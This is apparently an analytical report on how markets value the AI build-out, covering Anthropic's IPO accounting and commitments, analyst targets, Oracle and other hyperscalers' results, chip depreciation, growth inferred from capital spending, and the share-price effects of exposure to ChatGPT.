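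Suppose a lender gives a company $100 in return for a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. The company records a debt of $100. If the shares rise to $30, the lender can claim shares worth $300. If the company carries the note at its current market value, it must then record a debt of $300 and a loss of $200, even though no money has left the company. If the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

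The same happened at Anthropic on a huge scale as investors raised its valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. The increase made the company appear to lose more money, whereas a fall would have produced an accounting profit. Mowshowitz adds that the notes had in effect already been converted, so the company would not have to repay them in cash.

New shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and a fully diluted share count already includes that cost. An analyst who divides the company's value among 18 billion shares and also subtracts the notes as debt counts the cost twice.

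The revaluation and the operating loss together make up about $73 billion of the net loss. Other non-operating items and taxes make up the remaining roughly $7.7 billion.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has promised far more money to its suppliers than its customers have promised to Anthropic. Estimates of the total differ mainly because they cover different contracts and dates.

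| Source and date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, 26 October | at least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing |
| Kahn, 26 October | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and leases of chips |
| Mowshowitz, 28 October | roughly $800 billion | Compute commitments, rounded |
| Rijo, on the filing of 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

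The last figure is the most complete. It comes from Anthropic's amended filing, since the company left this total blank in the October version. Nearly all of the money is for computing and infrastructure. Some of the increase reflects newer information. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

Rijo reports that the payments stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would come to $45 billion a year, a little more than half of October's run-rate revenue. The bills may well come sooner, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The sale brings this to almost $250 billion before fees, a little over a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay.

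At the end of June, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of business it had not yet delivered. Around 80% of its first-half revenue came from companies that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

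A hypothetical lab with $100 of revenue, $60 of fixed computing bills and $25 of other costs earns $15. If customers spend 20% less and the costs stay the same, it loses $5. Shareholders have reason to apply a higher discount rate to a business whose profit is this sensitive to demand.

So far, Anthropic's customers have increased their spending rather than left. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Anthropic also offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. But this record covers a period of extraordinary growth, so it is weak evidence of how customers would behave in a recession or after a rival released a much cheaper model.

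Anthropic's borrowing terms also give a clue about the right discount rate, which can't be observed directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement with the chip company Broadcom in which notes cover the rent on chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, so $42 billion borrowed today would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Shareholders should normally demand a higher return than lenders, because lenders have the first claim if a company runs short of money. A 10% discount rate, which makes Anthropic's valuation much easier to justify, would give shareholders only one percentage point more than the notes pay. The comparison is rough, because a supplier may set its interest rate as part of a larger deal.

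### AI that builds its successors

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus of a coming "age of miracles" and of "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, which then develops its own successors. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

The dangers appear among the risk factors, a section of about 94 pages that also covers ordinary matters such as reliance on a few large customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned of a "considerable safety risk" if AI systems develop their own successors, especially if progress then speeds up sharply. Mowshowitz thinks the company downplayed the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI mostly as a routine engineering problem. Companies have some reason to word claims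 about the distant future cautiously in a first share sale, because US law protects forecasts less there than in a listed company's later reports.

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, judging by internal estimates of future models. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Nolan describes as roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven largely by automated research. Nolan reports that, as of 10 November, the company said no current model had crossed the threshold.

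Shareholders could take this as good or bad news. Faster research might bring better models and more revenue sooner, but it might also lead Anthropic to slow its own work, since the company said it was considering policy changes "to keep humans in control of frontier model development".

No event study can show which view prevailed or measure how the offering's most direct claim about transformative AI affected the price. Anthropic had no public share price when it made the claim, and it disclosed the third-quarter loss and the $895 billion of commitments in the same document.

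Even if the plan works, buyers of the shares will have little say over what Anthropic does with the results. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors might therefore deliberately give up some of the enormous profits that a shareholder expects from self-improving AI.

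### How analysts reached their targets

Within a week of the debut, several research firms had published price targets, which are estimates of what a share should be worth, usually in about a year. Seyfferth (2026), in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, reports that New Street recommended the shares before trading began. The table converts each target into a value for the whole company and compares it with October's revenue run rate of $81 billion and with the roughly $195 billion in revenue that Anthropic reportedly forecasts for 2028. The multiples were calculated for this report and may differ from those the analysts used.

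| Firm | Target | Implied value | Multiple of October run rate | Multiple of 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Street | $105 | $1.9 trillion | 23 | 10 |
| Wedbush | $120 | $2.2 trillion | 27 | 11 |
| Canaccord | $135 | $2.4 trillion | 30 | 12 |
| Oppenheimer | $150 | $2.7 trillion | 33 | 14 |
| Melius | $155 | $2.8 trillion | 34 | 14 |

Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian estimated that AI for knowledge work is a $10 trillion market today and will exceed $17 trillion in five years, according to 中财网's *Wedbush看好Anthropic AI知识市场10万亿潜力* (2026). Anthropic has about 0.8% of that market. If it kept the same share, a $17 trillion market would bring it roughly $140 billion a year, less than it reportedly expects to earn in 2028. Market growth alone would therefore not support Wedbush's target, which depends on Anthropic winning a much larger share. Wedbush expects this to happen as Claude becomes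 an everyday office tool and existing customers buy more products.

New Street expects revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030, which would be about 3% of Wedbush's future market and six times October's run rate. Even so, its target is the lowest of the five, at less than four times that revenue.

Melius based its $155 target price for Anthropic on profits. 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius expects long-run earnings of more than $5 a share and an operating margin above 30%. The target is 31 times earnings of $5. With 18 billion shares, such earnings would total $90 billion a year, which would require about $375 billion of revenue at a 30% margin and a 20% tax rate. Melius also assumes that research will take up a smaller share of revenue, even though the research budget funds Anthropic's plan to automate AI development.

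All three firms' assumptions describe an exceptionally large and profitable software company, and none visibly include an AI that builds its own successors. An investor could accept a price target of $120 or $155 and still think transformative AI is decades away.

None of the five firms is among the 22 underwriters that Anthropic lists, so they did not earn fees from selling these shares. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though brokers still have some reason to favour a popular stock that their clients want to trade. Analysts at the underwriting banks customarily wait about 25 days after a listing before they publish, so their first reports would be due in mid-December.

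Sceptics thought the price was too high even before analysts set their price targets. At $82.78 a share, Anthropic was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the shares, like those in most IPOs, "probably came in overpriced". Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX warned that a slowdown in building data centres could slow Anthropic's development.

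The valuations published before the IPO support the same conclusion. Damodaran's $1.48 trillion is equivalent to about $82 a share, almost exactly the offer price, and New Constructs' $144 billion to only $8. The analysts who set targets of $120 and above could answer that the multiple of 40 makes such a fast-growing company look more expensive than it is, since the same $1.5 trillion was only about 18 times October's run rate and 8 times the 2028 forecast.

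### What moved the price

The share price rose 52% in nine days, from about $81 at the close on 24 November to $123.18. In Peterson's main setting, the annual revenue needed in year ten would have risen from about $2.3 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Nothing investors learned about AI in those nine days seems to justify such a change, and several other factors affected the price.

Anthropic's share price moved partly with other AI shares. When it fell below the offer price on 24 November, the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius dropped about 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). But Anthropic had also fallen the day before, while AI infrastructure shares surged on the news that Jensen Huang was returning as Nvidia's chief executive. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggests that Anthropic's unusual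 governance and the supply of shares may have put buyers off.

The public offering also amounted to only about 6% of the fully diluted shares, so few shares were available to trade, and a small group of eager buyers or sellers could move the value of the entire company. Some of the buyers were funds that copy an index and have to buy the shares in it, regardless of any view on AI. The index provider MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and the analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. Traders who knew this was coming could buy earlier, which would help to explain why the shares rose 34% in the week to 2 December.

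Investors may also be paying extra for the stock because they have few other ways to own shares in a leading lab while OpenAI remains private. Analysts quoted in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) called it "the clearest public way to own frontier AI".

More Anthropic shares will become available for sale as its lock-ups, which bar employees and early investors from selling for a set period after an IPO, expire. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) names these expiries and sales by insiders as the main tests of whether the higher price will last. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold more than $280 million of shares in the IPO. Founders often sell some shares to spread their risk, so these sales are only weak evidence that the Amodeis thought $83 a share was too high.

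## Quarterly results of the data-centre builders and their suppliers

Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks. The companies that build data centres for AI, and Nvidia, which sells them chips, have published results every three months throughout the AI boom, so there are many more share-price reactions to study. A quarterly report mostly covers the three months just ended, but it often includes signed contracts, forecasts and spending plans that extend years ahead.

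### Oracle's order backlog

Oracle, a database company that now also rents out computing power for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $14.9 billion on 9 September 2025. The results fell short of analysts' forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle's stock makes biggest single-day gain in 26 years* (2025), yet the shares closed almost 36% higher the next day. On a basic share count, the rise added roughly $240 billion to Oracle's market value.

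Investors were reacting to Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it had not yet earned (in accounting terms, "remaining performance obligations"). Oracle (2025) announced a backlog of $455 billion, more than four times that of a year earlier. Analysts had expected about $180 billion, according to AIBars' *Oracle Stock Surges 40% in a Single Day to Record High* (2025). Oracle also forecast that its cloud infrastructure revenue, from renting out computing and storage, would grow from $18 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2026 to $144 billion four years later. It said most of this revenue was already in the backlog.

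An investor who wants 15% a year needs the extra $240 billion of market value to grow to about $480 billion in five years. That is more than three times the cloud infrastructure revenue Oracle forecast for the final year, and earning that revenue would involve heavy costs. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* noted at the time that Oracle would have to spend more on data centres to meet the forecast.

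Much of the backlog also depended on one customer, OpenAI. Parameter's *Oracle (ORCL) Stock Explodes Higher as AI Contracts Drive Backlog* mentions a reported $300 billion contract with the company, which would be about two thirds of the backlog if all of it was included. According to press reports, the contract runs for roughly five years, or about $60 billion a year. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $36 billion for 2026, so it can pay only if its sales grow very fast or investors keep funding it. Oracle's backlog therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own expectations and was not independent evidence that demand for AI would grow.

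Three months later Oracle's shares fell 11% in a day, even though its backlog had grown to $523 billion, slightly above forecasts. Ford and King (2025), in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*, report that Oracle spent about $12 billion on data centres and equipment in the quarter, when analysts had expected $8.25 billion. It also raised its spending plan for the fiscal year by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. Earnings per share were $2.26 against a forecast of $1.64, helped by the sale of a stake in a chipmaker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Oracle slide 10% on revenue miss and rising capital expenditures* (2025).

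The new contracts would also bring in money slowly. *Oracle Shares Plunge Over 10% as AI Spending Surge Outpaces Revenue Growth* (Sun, 2025) reports that $68 billion of added bookings would produce only $4 billion of extra revenue in fiscal 2027. Oracle had free cash flow of minus $10 billion and about $106 billion of debt. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default rose to about 1.41% of the amount insured, the highest since 2009.

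Oracle's shares closed at $198.85 on 11 December, about 18% below their price before the September jump. On the day of the jump they had traded at about $328, according to Bloomberg's *Bullish Oracle Options Holders In Line for $1.5 Billion Windfall* (2025).

Oracle's shares could have fallen without investors losing faith in AI. One analyst quoted by Ford and King linked the gloom to doubts about OpenAI, which faced stronger competition from Google. Oracle's sales forecast for the next quarter probably mattered less, since press reports disagreed about it. Reuters' *Oracle forecasts miss Wall Street targets while spending rises, shares slide 10%* (2025) described the forecast as below analysts' estimates, while Ford and King described it as in line.

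Oracle's cloud business has since grown roughly as forecast. Oracle (2026) reported on 10 September that quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue had risen 121% to $7.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $29.6 billion, close to the $32 billion Oracle had forecast a year earlier for fiscal 2027. The backlog reached $664 billion, and the shares rose nearly 8% after hours, according to AllMind's *Oracle's quarterly revenue beats estimates as AI boom drives cloud demand*.

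Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares during the quarter, and its credit rating fell in July. In June, *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that worries about spending had again outweighed good results. Investors who bought in September 2025 may have been right about Oracle's revenue and still paid too much, because earning it took more capital than they expected.

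### Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Other companies' results show a similar tension between growth and its cost. The table compares some reported figures with analysts' forecasts at the time.

| Results | Reported figure | Forecast | Share move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 9 September 2025 | Backlog of $455 billion | about $180 billion | +36% |
| Meta, 29 October 2025 | Revenue of $51.2 billion | $49.4 billion | −11% |
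| Nvidia, 19 November 2025 | Revenue of $57.0 billion | $54.9 billion | −3% |
| Oracle, 10 December 2025 | Capital spending of $12 billion | $8.25 billion | −11% |
| Microsoft, 28 January 2026 | Capital spending of $37.5 billion | $34.3 billion | −10% |
| Meta, 28 January 2026 | Revenue of $59.9 billion | $58.6 billion | +10% |
| Oracle, 10 September 2026 | Backlog of $664 billion | $640 billion | nearly +8% after hours |

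Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, beat revenue forecasts in October 2025. It also raised the lower end of its 2025 spending plan, to $70–72 billion, and said that spending would grow by a "notably larger" amount in 2026. The shares fell 11%. In January 2026 it said it planned to spend $115–135 billion that year, nearly double the year before, and the shares rose 10%. It also forecast revenue of $53.5–56.5 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected about $51.4 billion. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so investors had to judge whether AI was improving that business. They seem to have accepted much higher spending once it came with faster sales growth.

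Microsoft reported on the same evening as Meta, and its shares fell 10%. Its capital spending was higher than expected, and sales at Azure, its cloud business, grew 39%, just short of a typical forecast of 39.4%. Microsoft also disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. Investors learned all three facts within hours, so an event study can't show which mattered most.

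Nvidia's results in November 2025 were better than expected, and it forecast $65 billion of revenue for the following quarter, about $3 billion above analysts' estimates. The shares rose about 5% the next morning but closed 3% lower. The Nasdaq Composite index also fell about 2% that day, so if Nvidia normally moves in step with the index, only about one percentage point of the fall was specific to the company. Good results may also lift Nvidia's shares less than one would expect because its sales come from its customers' capital spending. Investors who doubt that Meta and Microsoft can afford to keep spending have reason to doubt that Nvidia's sales will last.

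### What the forward-looking figures leave out

A backlog shows promised revenue but not profit. Suppose a customer agrees to pay a data-centre company $20 a year for five years. This adds $100 to the backlog at signing, whether or not the customer later pays in full. The company spends $60 on equipment at the start and $5 a year on power and staff. If the customer pays for all five years, the company makes a $15 profit. If the customer goes bankrupt after three, the company has received $60 and spent $75, and must find someone else to rent the equipment.

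Guidance covers only a small part of the period that determines a fast-growing company's value, but investors use it as a clue to later growth. On 1 December 2026, shares in the software company Rubrik fell by more than 13% and those in Okta, another software company, by almost 5% after disappointing forecasts, although both companies had just reported better results than expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Managers also choose their own guidance, and a cautious forecast is easier to beat.

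Capital spending plans are hard to compare because companies count different things. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that, at the height of the build-out, Oracle's data centres may hold 1.3 to 2 times as much computing equipment as its reported spending suggests. Some customers bring their own chips or pay for them in advance, which also reduces how much Oracle has to borrow. Rented buildings may appear in the figures only years later. The value of leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet started, mainly for data centres, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

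Higher spending doesn't always mean more computing power. In April 2026 Meta raised its spending plan for the year to $125–145 billion, partly because components had become more expensive.

Cloud growth tracks demand more closely because customers are already using the service. But when chips are scarce, growth also depends on how many a company gives to its cloud customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if the company had given all its newest chips to cloud customers instead of keeping some for its own products and research. Some of the growth comes from labs that the cloud companies have invested in, so part of the money may return to the company that supplied it.

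### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, rather than subtracting the whole price from its profit in the year of purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. On $60 billion of chips, depreciation is $10 billion a year if the company expects them to last six years and $20 billion a year if it expects them to last three. Suppose the chips bring in $25 billion a year after power and other running costs. The company reports a yearly profit of $15 billion under the six-year estimate and $5 billion under the three-year estimate, even though it paid the same $60 billion in cash.

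The gap widens if the company keeps buying. If it buys $60 billion of chips a year for three years, annual depreciation reaches $30 billion with a six-year life and $60 billion with a three-year life. If it keeps buying at that rate, depreciation with the six-year life also reaches $60 billion in year six. A long assumed life therefore raises reported profits most when spending is growing quickly, as it has been since 2024.

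Large technology companies have mostly lengthened their assumptions. Wachter and Wachter collected these changes from company filings.

| Company | Assumed server life | Effect on profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years to six, from fiscal 2023 | about $3.7 billion higher in the first year |
| Alphabet | Four years to six, from 2023 | $3.9 billion higher in the first year |
| Meta | Four years to 5.5 in three steps, the last in 2025 | about $2.9 billion higher in 2025 from the last step |
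| Amazon | Six years back to five for some equipment, in 2025 | $217 million lower per quarter |

The dispute became prominent in November 2025, when Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that chips last only two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's rapid release of better chips supports his case. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the new Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. Amazon said it assumed a shorter lifespan because AI was developing faster, and took a $920 million charge for equipment it retired early.

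Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of the data-centre company CoreWeave, told CNBC that the company's A100s were fully booked. He said that when a contract for some newer H100 chips ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

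Everyone in this argument had money at stake. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, while Nvidia and CoreWeave benefit if buyers and lenders believe that chips last. Amazon's decision to shorten the assumed lifespan of its equipment is more persuasive because it lowered the company's own profits, but the cut was only from six years to five and applied only to some equipment. CoreWeave's rental prices are the most direct evidence that old chips can still earn money, but they come from a period of shortage. If supply catches up with demand, customers may abandon older chips first, since newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

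How long the chips actually last affects cash as well as reported profit. A company that wants to keep $60 billion of chips running has to spend about $10 billion a year on replacements if they last six years and $20 billion if they last three. The labs pay for these replacements directly or through their cloud bills, so chip lifetime also affects whether they can reach the cash margins that their valuations require.

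### What the spending implies about economic growth

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use capital spending to infer how much economic growth the companies' managers expect from AI. They assume managers invest until the last dollar spent adds exactly a dollar of value. If so, a sudden rise in spending shows how much more productive managers believe AI has become.

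Their main calculation uses this formula:

M = (I / K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

M is the factor by which productivity in the AI sector must have risen, I is total investment from 2024 to 2027, K is the value of the sector's equipment before the boom, and d is the fraction of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. In the model, a company whose productivity doubles wants twice as much equipment. It buys the extra equipment in the first year and replaces worn-out equipment in all four. Adding up these purchases and solving for M gives the formula.

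Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter wore out each year, so the stock of equipment, K, is $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion. They put investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which is 3.95 times K. The formula then gives M = (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7.

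Unlike the reverse valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, this method doesn't require a guess at the discount rate, which cancels out as long as it stays the same before and after the boom.

To estimate growth, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Total addition to GDP |
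|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | one | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Weighted by probability, AI adds about 26% to GDP, but only the moderate scenario follows from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, consistent with the wide range of published forecasts. The moderate scenario adds about 0.8% a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, which would be a large effect for a single industry and far more than task-based studies predict. One such study, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, found a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Still, managers could justify the whole build-out without expecting AI to transform the economy by 2030.

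For later years, Wachter and Wachter infer a 4% yearly chance of another boom from the low dividends on American shares relative to their price. This step is weaker because they attribute all of the market's expected dividend growth to AI and ignore share buybacks, which American companies often use instead of dividends to return cash to shareholders.

Even the factor of 2.7 is sensitive to the inputs. The next table shows new calculations with the same formula.

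| Assumption | Rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.7 times |
| Equipment lasts three years | 3.0 times |
| Equipment lasts six years | 2.3 times |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 forecast | 2.4 times |
| Only two thirds of the investment is justified | 1.9 times |
| Only one third of the investment is justified | 1.2 times |

The fourth row matters because the 2027 figure of $1,090 billion makes up 44% of the total, and no company had issued a formal forecast for that year. The last two rows reflect the possibility that companies are overspending to beat one another. Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force* describes a model by the Bank for International Settlements in which companies race to win most of the market. Each company may be acting sensibly even though they cannot all win, and AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in a cautious case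 and about three times in another.

Wachter and Wachter discuss this problem, as well as the chance that managers are too optimistic. They also calculate the factor for each company, which is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's high figure may mostly reflect its small initial cloud business and its attempt to catch up, rather than extraordinary confidence. Spending could also understate what companies expect from AI, because those with little competition might hold back investment to keep prices high.

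The share price falls at Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are some evidence against the central assumption that the last dollar of investment is worth exactly a dollar. If it were, a plan to spend somewhat more should barely lower the share price. Investors may have thought that part of the new spending was worth less than it cost, or they may have learned that the same data centres would be more expensive. Either way, capital spending reflects managers' beliefs, which shareholders don't always share.

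### What the law protects

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies some freedom to make long-range forecasts by limiting investors' ability to sue when a forecast turns out to be wrong. A company can rely on this "safe harbor" if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors generally still have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, from bringing its own case, and it doesn't protect false statements about the present.

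Oracle's September 2025 release contains both a forward-looking statement, the forecast of $144 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue, and a claim about existing contracts, the $455 billion backlog. Its safe-harbor notice warns about the supply of chips and data-centre capacity. The notice doesn't specifically mention the risk that a large customer might be unable to pay, but it refers readers to a fuller list of risks in Oracle's filings.

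Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor. The usual justification is that a company going public has no public record of forecasts and results, so investors have little basis for judging its new ones. Buyers can also sue over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbor can cover forecasts in its quarterly reports, so investors may soon hear more explicit claims about the 2030s.

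### Would less frequent reports lengthen investors' horizons?

American companies may soon be able to report half-yearly instead of quarterly. The SEC has required quarterly filings since 1970, but on 5 May 2026 it proposed making them optional, as Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. Every company that now files quarterly could choose half-yearly reports, and would make that choice once a year for the whole year.

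Many investors object to the SEC's proposal to make quarterly reporting optional. *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) reports a survey in which most investors favoured quarterly reports, and *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes warnings from professional bodies about wider information gaps and higher costs. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counted more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The total partly reflects the group's success in getting people to write. In August the group said that the SEC was moving ahead anyway. The law firm Davis Polk, in *SEC proposes making quarterly reporting optional*, expected no final rule before the end of 2026 and was unsure whether one would come in time for reports in 2027.

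Supporters of less frequent reporting often argue that quarterly deadlines push managers to neglect the long term, and there is some evidence for this. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied American companies that had to report more often between 1950 and 1970. The companies changed at different times, so the study could compare those that had switched with those that had not. It found that companies cut investment substantially after they began to report more often.

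By contrast, *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant change in investment after Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007. Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, and fewer than one in ten companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. However, British companies could meet the rule with a brief written update, so the change was milder than a switch to full quarterly accounts. The American study tested full reports, but in a stock market of more than half a century ago.

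Frequent reporting may even help companies whose profits are years away. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*, found that shareholders required a lower return from companies that reported more often. A lower required return would raise the present value of profits expected in 2035.

The AI build-out is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the short-termism argument. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied raised their combined capital spending from $150 billion in 2023 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, while reporting results every quarter. They might have spent even more without quarterly pressure, but after the share-price falls at Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, some of their shareholders would probably have preferred them to spend less.

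## Share prices of employers whose staff do work that AI can do

Most listed companies will buy AI rather than sell it, and its main promise for them is a smaller wage bill. If investors expect those savings, shares in companies with many desk workers should react when a better model appears. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) tested this using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next two weeks, shares in the companies whose staff did the most work suited to AI gained about 5% relative to shares in the companies whose staff did the least. The study, which the Journal of Finance has accepted, attributes the gap to expected savings on labour. Research on later models and on AI agents has had more mixed results.

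### From the wage bill to profit

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 and spends $40 on wages and $45 on other costs. A language model halves the time needed for 35% of the staff's work, so the company needs 17.5% less labour and saves $7. The software costs $1. Whether the company keeps the other $6 depends on its competitors and customers.

| Case | Revenue | Wages | Software | Other costs | Profit |
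|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $40 | $0 | $45 | $15 |
| The company keeps the saving | $100 | $33 | $1 | $45 | $21 |
| Rivals save as much, and prices fall 6% | $94 | $33 | $1 | $45 | $15 |
| Customers do some of the work themselves with AI, and revenue falls 20% | $80 | $33 | $1 | $45 | $1 |

In the second row, profit rises by 40%. In the third, customers get all the benefit. The last row overstates the loss, because a real company would cut other costs as its sales fell, but it shows that a company can automate successfully and still lose most of its profit. A company might also keep all its staff and use the time saved to sell more. Nobody could know in advance whether shares in exposed companies would rise or fall, so the direction of the move is informative.

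### Scoring tasks, jobs and companies

The study starts from O\*NET, a US database that describes 923 occupations as lists of tasks, 19,265 in all. It takes its scoring rules from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model read each one-sentence task description and gave it one of three scores:

- 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality. Adjusting a telemarketer's sales script is an example.
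- 0.5 if it would do so only with extra software built around it, as in reviewing a restaurant's financial transactions.
- 0 otherwise, as in connecting heating equipment.

About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Exposure averaged 40% for white-collar occupations and 9% for manual and service occupations.

A company's exposure is the average for its occupations, weighted by the proportion of staff in each. Eisfeldt and colleagues took these proportions from online career profiles as of March 2022 and scored 2,518 listed American companies. The average score was 35%. IBM and Intuit were among the most exposed large companies, and Starbucks and Walmart were among the least.

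A high score means that AI could speed up much of the work, not that the workers will lose their jobs. Schubert, of UCLA, roughly estimates the possible saving by multiplying the wage bill by the exposed share of tasks and by 50%, as in the example above. He told a conference session recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that the estimate for all occupations together is around $1 trillion a year with the AI models of 2023.

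### The gap after ChatGPT's release

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the companies into five groups by exposure, gave larger companies more weight, and subtracted the return of the least exposed group from that of the most exposed. The difference averaged 0.45% a day over eleven trading days, and the revised version by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang still puts the total at 5%. The daily difference was 0.44% after adjusting for how each group usually moves with the market, and 0.35% after also adjusting for company size, valuation, profitability and investment.

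The two groups had not clearly differed in the three months before the release, and the gap did not close in the three months after it. The gap widened again in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. In the study's first version, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the cumulative gap at more than 9% by the end of March.

The 5% gap is small compared with the possible savings. Average exposure was 44.5% in the top group and 26.1% in the bottom group. If every company had the wages and profit of the example, got the full saving immediately and kept it permanently, the top group's value would have risen by about 25 percentage points more than the bottom group's. By this new calculation, investors priced in about a fifth of the potential difference. They may have doubted that companies would keep the savings, or expected the savings to take many years.

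The effect of exposure varied by industry. The first version found that financial companies as a whole lost value after the release, although the more exposed ones did better than the rest. In real estate and rental, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them. The gain from exposure was also larger for companies with more data of their own or staff skilled in handling it. According to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the staff's skills mattered more than access to the data. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that such advantages are hard to copy, so new entrants couldn't compete away all the gains.

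### Core and supplemental tasks

O\*NET separates the core tasks of an occupation from supplemental ones. Proofreaders and web developers are exposed to AI mainly through core tasks, so a model that does these well might replace them. Financial managers are exposed mainly through supplemental tasks, so a model might leave them more time for their main work.

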